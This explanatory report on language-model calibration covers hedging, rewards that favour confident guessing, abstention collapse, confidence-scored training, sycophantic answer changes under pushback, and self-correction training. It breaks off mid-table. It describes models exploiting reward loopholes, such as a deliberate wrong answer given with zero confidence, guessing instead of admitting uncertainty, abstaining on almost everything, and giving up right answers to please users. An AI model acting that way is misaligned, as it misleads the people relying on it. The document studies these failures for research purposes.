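Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 20 wrong. If it ends every answer with "Please consult a doctor", readers can't tell from that sentence which 20 to distrust. If it instead writes "I'm not sure about this" on 25 answers, 15 of them wrong, a reader who checks only those 25 will catch 15 of the 20 errors. A model can therefore give too many routine caveats and too few useful ones, for example by ending every answer with the sentence about doctors while stating a wrong dose as fact.

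Developers can make caveats routine by rewarding them, and the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied rewarded safety disclaimers. Developers also cut caveats in product updates, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report for GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026.

A model can also learn to hedge because vague claims are hard to mark wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes this risk in training image-captioning models, where "possibly a dog" is safer than "a dog". Its remedy allows each caption some hedges without penalty, with more for longer captions. Each hedge beyond that limit multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1}$, about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut the reward to 61% of its original value.

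Readers also treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants relied on the reply about 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

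In a longer version of the experiment, new groups of 25 people saw 50 full answers each and learned after every choice whether it had been right. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, participants chose correctly in 97% of rounds. Another group, which saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20, chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, although the later answers hedged in the right places. A group that instead saw five hedges on correct answers did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%, so early overconfidence did more lasting harm than early needless hedging.

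*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how misplaced hedges affect whether people accept what a system says. When the experimenters put hedges on exactly the incorrect turns, people's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system placed hedges based on its own estimate of uncertainty, 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the errors it flagged fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct turns it flagged fell from 87% to 49%. The differences in the second condition were not statistically significant, so the effect of misplaced hedges remains uncertain.

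### How preference training removes doubt

The best-known early evidence comes from GPT-4's calibration plots on multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI published in 2023. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints them. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. The plots compare the model's accuracy with the probability it gave to the letters A, B, C and D, not with any certainty it expressed in writing.

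The pretraining loss favours calibration. If a model gave 80% to options that were right only 70% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss. Preference training has no such tendency. Suppose a model gives option A 60% and option B 40%, and these probabilities are accurate. A reward model then scores A 0.3 points higher. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies A's odds by $e^{3}$, about 20, which raises A's probability to 97%, even though the chance that A is correct is still 60%.

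Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence RLHF models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But preference training distorts stated confidence too.

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after RLHF. The earlier versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the later ones expressed certainty more often. To look for a cause, the team had an open reward model score replies that consisted only of an opening phrase. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. The human comparisons used to train that reward model showed a much smaller bias against doubt, with hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Raters did not favour emphatic certainty either, since it was also slightly more common in rejected texts. The reward model's scores and the raters'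 preferences were measured on different texts, which limits the comparison between them.

To test how stated confidence affects reward, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached different confidence scores to two copies of the same answer. One copy ended with a random score from 7 to 10, and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when raters had rejected the answer. When Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO, accuracy generally improved on their six test sets, but the calibration of stated confidence got worse.

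One of their remedies changes the reward during PPO. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what is left, and adjusts that score:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer alone, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. If the answer scores one point below average, the signs reverse. The other remedy retrains the reward model to score preferred answers higher when they state high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they state low confidence. On grade-school maths with Llama3-8B, it reduced the calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Neither remedy uses reference answers, so both depend on the reward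 model to tell good answers from bad, and both would still reward confidence in a persuasive wrong answer.

Reward models are still biased against hedging, though much of their length bias is gone. In 2026 tests by Fein and colleagues, every reward model scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed doubt. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The correction the researchers used for length also significantly reduced this bias in every model.

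A preference for directness can be reasonable, because a direct correct answer serves readers better than a hedged correct one. Fein and colleagues' standard reflects this by ranking direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. Suppose these earn 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 points. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p$ on average when direct and $0.8p + 0.3(1-p)$ when hedged, so hedging earns more when $p$ is below 60%. If a hedge instead lowers the score of both right and wrong answers, hedging always earns less on average. Such scoring is enough to suppress expressions of doubt, although another proposed cause is that chat models play an expert who is never wrong.

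### Why guessing pays

An automatic check cannot penalise a doubtful tone, but it can still encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A student who is 60% sure earns 0.6 points on average by guessing and nothing by writing "I don't know". They prove that under such grading, declining to give a definite answer is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

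The argument is about why hallucinations, or plausible false statements, survive later training. Hallucinations begin in pretraining. No pattern links people's names to their birthdays, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it not to answer those questions. Yet when they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

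They blame the tests that developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its instructions an admission of doubt might still rank below a fair answer with false details. Adding a separate test for hallucinations would not solve this problem, because a model that admits doubt would still lose points on nearly all the other tests. By contrast, developers can stop a model from opening every answer with "Certainly" by adding one test for it, because the word hardly affects other scores.

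Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains on average by answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which is the same as } p > t.$$

For a model that is 60% sure, the choices work out as follows:

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
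|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The right amount of caution depends on the task, and a model told the threshold can adapt to it. If the penalty is unstated, scores depend partly on how bold or cautious each model happens to be.

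This is an argument about incentives, and the paper includes no training experiment. Benchmarks influence a model through its developers' choices, and developers could in principle choose differently. Verifiable rewards affect the model directly, because the check that scores an answer also supplies the training signal. Suppose a model trained with GRPO samples eight answers to a question. Two are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the other six have −0.25. Training therefore makes abstaining less likely, just as it does wrong answers. If none of the eight is right, every advantage is zero, so training on them doesn't make abstaining more likely.

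*TruthRL* (2025) reports that abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under a binary reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies the same reasoning to other failures, arguing that training on grade-school maths can make a model invent tool results because the model has learned always to produce a number.

### When penalties lead to constant abstention

A simple fix is a three-way reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If one of two sampled answers abstains and the other is wrong, the average reward is −0.5, so abstaining now has an advantage of +0.5. In the *TruthRL* experiments, models trained with this reward still abstained a meaningful amount of the time.

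A fixed three-way reward can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes runs in which the model abstained on almost everything early in training and did not recover. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, and a weak model's eight answers to a hard question include seven wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average is −0.875, so the abstention has an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.125. Repeated over many hard questions, this makes abstaining more common. Once all eight answers abstain, they all score 0, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. The model no longer produces the occasional right answer that would reinforce attempting the question.

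*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A scoring rule can have the right optimum and still lead training away from it. The paper argues that the drift penalty can also fail to pull the policy back at the same point.

Collapse is not inevitable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward based on retrieved documents that let a model avoid the penalty for an error by expressing doubt. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in a set about little-known facts and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It would otherwise have got most of these wrong, but it also lost some right answers, and accuracy fell by up to 15% of its earlier level. The paper's explanation is that the smallest change in behaviour that would raise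 the reward was to keep the answers the model was sure of and express doubt about the rest.

### Rewards that score stated confidence

Developers can also ask for an answer and a confidence together, and reward both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward for correctness:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

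$$p\,\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is never positive and is zero when $q = p$, so the model gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by reporting its true probability of being right. If that probability is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for reporting 60% and 0.20 for reporting either 100% or 20%. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, finding an answer that is more likely to be right also raises the average reward.

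Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were only the squared-error penalty, a model that honestly reported its probability $p$ of being correct would average $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 at 60%. A model that gave a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0. The correctness term removes this loophole if its weight is large enough. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic score, another standard way to grade probabilities, would reopen it. Even with the correctness term, an honest model at 60% would average about −0.07, while a deliberate error would score 0.

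Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that certainty would often be unwarranted. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
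| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The correctness-only model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 37 points, the same error it would have if it always claimed 100% confidence. It gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 50% of the time, no better than chance. The reward for confidence raised this to 69%. The correctness-only model had a lower calibration error than the base model on HotpotQA because its accuracy had risen, but its calibration was worse than the base model's on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed.

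The model with the confidence reward also writes an analysis of its own uncertainty, which lengthens its output from 92 tokens to 249. When Damani and colleagues told this model to skip the analysis, its output fell to 113 tokens and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 points to 9. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 37 points to 34. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward, and most of the extra length was not needed for it.

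An error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. On new kinds of question, the trained model's confidence in contradictory answers to the same question could also add up to more than 100%. The experiment measured confidence only as a number in a marked field, so it did not test whether the model's prose would hedge in the same places.

Several papers from 2026 try to make such training more reliable. The mathematics above describes the best possible outcome, but Ma, Wen and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) that the updates for accuracy and calibration can conflict during training. Their method separates the two and matches the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) changes the algorithm so that training first corrects answers with misplaced confidence.

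The results of feedback training also depend on how the model states its confidence beforehand. If it writes "95%" after nearly every answer, it almost never samples a lower number for the reward to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first teaches the model by imitation to use a wider range of numbers, which improved later training in tests on 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead reads a confidence directly from the model, so that training can adjust it without the noise of sampling a number.

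### Does reasoning training help?

Reasoning at length gives a model more chances to detect uncertainty, and some evidence suggests that this improves its calibration. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning-trained models with ordinary models from the same four families. They asked each model to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning-trained models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

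Higher accuracy alone does not explain why reasoning-trained models are better calibrated. On the trivia set TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a related reasoning-trained model had nearly the same accuracy, 71.8% and 72.7%, but their calibration errors were 12.9 and 4.2 points. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. Yoon and colleagues also cut chains of thought short at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration improved gradually as the reasoning-trained models explored alternatives and checked their work, and it worsened when the researchers removed those steps. Examples of this style of reasoning also improved ordinary models' calibration. The paper's tables show identical results for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set is probably a copying error. The other four models follow the same pattern.

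Unanswerable questions give the opposite result. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A good response would abstain, either by asking for the weight or by pointing out that it is missing. Two reasoning-trained models abstained 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. This held even for maths and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. Giving one of them a longer chain of thought raised its accuracy but did not improve abstention, and worsened it on one maths set.

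Both of those models had learned to reason by imitating the output of other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues come closer in a second comparison in *AbstentionBench*, which tests Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. Imitation and DPO generally increased abstention where it was appropriate, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced it. Preference training can therefore teach a model to recognise some kinds of unanswerable question even while discouraging doubt about a particular answer.

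In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of the training data directly. They trained four models with PPO on competition maths, then repeated the runs with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for example with a key number missing. On those problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward.

| Model | Declines unanswerable maths: standard, then mixed training | Accuracy on MATH-500: standard, then mixed | Accuracy on AMC 2023: standard, then mixed |
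|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 70%, 70% | 55%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 72%, 72% | 57%, 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 70%, 70% | 57%, 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 43%, 40% | 15%, 12% |

Standard training had nearly eliminated refusals, but a small change to the data restored them in the three larger models. Those models also learned to decline unanswerable factual questions, which the training had not included. Training on the mixed data lowered scores on AMC 2023 by 3 to 10 points, though that test has only 40 problems. Some of the problems that OpenAI's o3-mini altered to be unanswerable also still had an answer. In a manual check of a sample, about 87% of its changes were sound.

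These findings are consistent if estimating confidence and acting on it are separate skills. Yoon and colleagues required a confidence level and mostly measured how well it matched the model's accuracy. A model can correctly estimate its chance of being right at 55% and still give the answer, because the task doesn't instruct it to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, the models had to decide for themselves that no definite answer was justified. Their chains of thought often expressed doubt that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning-trained models also represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but don't include this in their answers.

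The later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning-trained and ordinary versions in six model families. The reasoning-trained versions tended to do worse on questions where they should have abstained, and they wrote long chains of thought before answering anyway.

Yoon and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the model that Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness, which appeared to claim certainty every time. The two studies used different models, and Damani and colleagues' model averaged only 92 tokens per output on HotpotQA, which left little room to explore alternatives. Long reasoning may improve the calibration of stated confidence even when training does not reward calibration.

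### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) measures guessing in commercial models with difficult factual questions from many fields. Its index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not get right. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Out of every 100 questions, they gave wrong answers to about 39 and 49, respectively.

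Accuracy has risen a great deal since then, but models still guess. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the test, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy measured up to then, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%.

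The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate overstates the change, because the rate is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and the newer model had fewer of those. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%. That increase cancels the gain in right answers, so both models have an index score of about 43. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 would rank higher. If each wrong answer subtracted three points, as it would at a threshold of 75%, Fable 5 would rank higher, because it would score about −1 and Fable 5.1 about −4.

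## Why do chat models without reasoning training rarely take back what they have said?

Chat models without reasoning training seldom withdraw a wrong answer unprompted, even when they can recognise the error in a separate conversation. As they write, their internal state often represents the wrong answer as true, and their training data contain few examples of writers correcting themselves partway through. They change answers more readily when a user asks them to reconsider, but then they give up right answers as well as wrong ones. In 2024, reinforcement learning over two attempts at a problem greatly reduced the harm from reconsidering maths answers, mainly by teaching a model to keep the correct ones.

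### Why a model might trust its own inventions

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to treat earlier text as evidence about the world. Web pages and books are full of facts the model hasn't learned yet, and using earlier words as evidence helps it predict later ones. For example, if a page says a bridge opened in 1932, a later mention of its fiftieth anniversary is likely to give the year as 1982. Because this works for most informative text, the model learns to do it with text in general.

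When a model writes an answer, the earlier words in that answer are its own. If it guesses "1932" as the date of a bridge, the guess adds no information about the bridge, but the model still treats it as evidence, as it learned to do with its training text. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a mismatch between the text a model was trained on and the text it processes in use.

Chat training can make this mismatch more harmful. It favours accurate, competent answers, so the model learns to write as an expert would, and an expert's statement is strong evidence. Suppose a model gives 1932 a 60% chance of being the right year and 1934 the other 40%, then happens to write "1932". If a stranger who is right 70% of the time had written that, the chance of 1932 would rise to 78%, and if an expert who is right 99% of the time had written it, to more than 99%. The chance should stay at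 60%, though, because the model sampled "1932" from its own probabilities, which adds no evidence. A model that treats its guess as expert testimony is therefore unlikely to withdraw it, and the expert it imitates would rarely need to write "I was wrong".

This is also hard to correct through training. A rater who knows the truth can reward a correct answer, but to teach a model to answer "I don't know" at the right moments, the rater must also know what the model has learned.

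### Simpler explanations

People who write example answers for chat models fix their mistakes before submitting them, so the models see few retractions to imitate. Raters may also see a retraction as a flaw and prefer an answer that was right from the start. Preference training would then make retractions rarer still. Neither explanation requires the model to trust its own errors, so the three make different predictions:

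| Explanation | Internal state after a wrong answer | What should bring retractions back |
|---|---|---|
| The model trusts its own text | Marks the answer as true | Making the text look less reliable |
| Few retractions in the training data | May mark it as false, though no retraction follows | Examples of retractions, even on other subjects |
| Raters dislike retractions | May mark it as false, though no retraction follows | Returning to the model from before preference training |

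The experiments below mostly concern the first two explanations. Researchers could isolate the effect of raters by counting one model's retractions before and after preference training, or by comparing a reward model's scores for the same answer with and without a retraction.

### Do models believe their own errors?

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract errors that they have the knowledge to correct. They gave three small chat models requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it in a separate conversation, for instance by giving that politician a different birthplace. They then had the model continue from its wrong answer. The models retracted 11–26% of these errors, and only 1.5–15% in a second set about the children of celebrities. Of the answers the models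 retracted, 77–99% were wrong.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier on unrelated trivia questions to tell true answers from false ones by the model's internal state. On the models' own answers, it was poor at detecting errors but much better at predicting retractions. The models usually didn't retract answers that the classifier labelled true, even when those answers were wrong. Shifting the internal state towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, right and wrong alike, and shifting it towards "true" nearly eliminated retractions. The shift towards "false" also made models keep writing. On the first set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped right after its answer 74% of the time, but almost never did so after this shift.

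This favours the view that models treat their wrong answers as correct over the view that they detect the errors but don't report them. It does not show that chat training causes this, because Yang and Jia did not test base models. Rereading the answer may not be the cause either, since whatever led the model to choose the wrong name could still lead it to judge that name correct a moment later.

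### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who appears to have made the error. He put the same mistake, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The self-correction blind spot is the share of its success that a model loses when the error is its own:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

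A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 21% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tsui attributes the gap to training data. In each of five widely used chat datasets, at least half the examples contained none of the words he counted as signs of correction, such as "wait", "no" and "however". Two large datasets written by reasoning-trained models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on his maths tests, though more than 98% of the examples were not about maths. This matches the prediction that examples on other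 subjects should help.

This doesn't rule out misplaced trust. Yang and Jia also fine-tuned models to retract errors, and found that the training worked largely by making the internal state track the truth more closely. A shortage of examples could therefore be why the trust persists. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, but that result is also ambiguous, because the word may trigger a habit of re-checking or the model may treat it as evidence that the writer has noticed a mistake.

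The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it does not estimate how often models miss their own. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and put them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these, and may not have known enough to correct the rest. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, however, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered steps in models' chains of thought and observed robust correction in a range of open models, including some without long reasoning training. They also counted silent repairs as corrections, meaning cases where a model continues with the right value without mentioning the error.

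### Recovery from going off topic

An ordinary chat model can interrupt itself under unusual conditions. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave models 38 requests for explanations while adding an unrelated concept to their internal state at every token. They asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards the concept of body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though with a stray reference to an optical law.

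Llama 3.3 70B restarted openly like this in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% of them the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models each restarted in at most 1.2% of theirs. Without the interference, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. Those answers were already good, so they had few glaring errors to correct.

In a further test, McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama the opening of an off-topic answer as if Llama had written it, then let it continue without interference. Llama restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. This counts against a strict version of the distribution-shift argument, since Llama doesn't always continue its own text as if an expert had written it. The argument could still hold for factual errors, because a wrong date in a fluent answer can't be detected by comparing the answer with the question, as an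 off-topic answer can.

Prompting and training both produced more restarts. Llama 3.3 70B's restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7% when it was instructed to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic. McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. This seems to conflict with Tsui's results from the same model, but in this experiment the interference continued after each restart, which may have limited how much the second attempt could improve.

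### Asking a model to check its work

If the trouble were only that models don't think to look back, asking them to do so should help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. No information came from outside, and accuracy usually fell:

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
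|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, grade-school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported large gains from such reviews. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to stop reviewing as soon as an answer was right, so a review could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. These questions were multiple-choice, so each instruction to try again also ruled out an option.

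Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt. After one review, Llama 2 scored 43.5% on the maths problems when it was told that its answer might be incorrect, and 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain.

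### What happens when a user asks "Are you sure?"

A user's doubt has a similar effect. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models of that period on seven classification tasks. Asking only "Are you sure?" made the models change 27.3% of their answers and lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. They changed 36.4% of their wrong answers and 24.8% of their right ones, so they could distinguish weak answers from strong ones to some extent. Across five challenges, including one from a user who claimed a doctorate, they changed an average of 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

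More recent models vary widely in how often they change an answer when challenged. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, but a false claim from the user changed 15–34%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that the two models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under several kinds of pushback. The same pushback led them to correct only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers.

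Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used arithmetic problems to distinguish models correcting their answers from models giving in to the user, with visible reasoning switched off. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed written working in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70–91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. Of the replies with working, 85–94% ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing working, and when a user stated the opposite opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

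A challenge helps most when it contains the answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of the errors, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. A fresh chat removes the model's earlier answer, so these errors can't have persisted because the model relied on what it had already said. The model had probably learned something false or nothing useful, unlike the models in Yang and Jia's test, which had the knowledge to reject their answers.

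Models rarely retract a statement on their own but often give way to a user. These behaviors are consistent if a model treats all text in its context as evidence, whether the model or a user wrote it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) supports this explanation. Wrong answers inserted into the context swayed models even when the answers were not attributed to a speaker. When models abandoned a right answer, they usually gave the new, wrong one a high probability.

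Much of this readiness to yield appears before preference training, though that training often gets the blame. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lineages of open models, each the training path that leads to one released model, through 741 saved stages. They planted a verdict on a moral question in each model's reply and then had a user push back. In most lineages the models already gave way before chat training began, and later stages raised or lowered the rate. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points soon after the developers added instruction-style text to the pretraining data. Later training lowered the rate in the chat version and raised it in the reasoning version.

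### SCoRe: learning to correct over two attempts

Since prompting had failed, researchers tried to train self-correction directly. The best-known attempt is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had a model solve a problem, then told it that there might be an error and asked for a second solution, without saying whether the first was right.

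They began with imitation. In one version, called STaR, Gemini 1.5 Flash trained on its own successful revisions. In another, Pair-SFT, it trained on wrong solutions paired with right ones. Kumar and colleagues also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes. On 500 competition maths problems, the results were as follows, with repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all problems:

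| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

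Training models to imitate examples of self-correction failed for two reasons. First, the examples contained the mistakes of the model that generated them, but the model's mistakes changed as it was trained. A model trained with Pair-SFT got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting new ones. Second, the models learned to copy their first attempt because that was the safest second attempt. In the most extreme case, they didn't turn any wrong answers into right ones or any right answers into wrong ones.

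Reinforcement learning solves the first problem, because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it doesn't automatically solve the second. A model can earn full reward on the training problems by getting the first attempt right and repeating it, without learning to correct anything. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow.

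SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong drift penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's. The model can't raise its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. Leaving out the drift penalty, the total is

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

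where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 2$, the four possible outcomes earn:

| First attempt, second attempt | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
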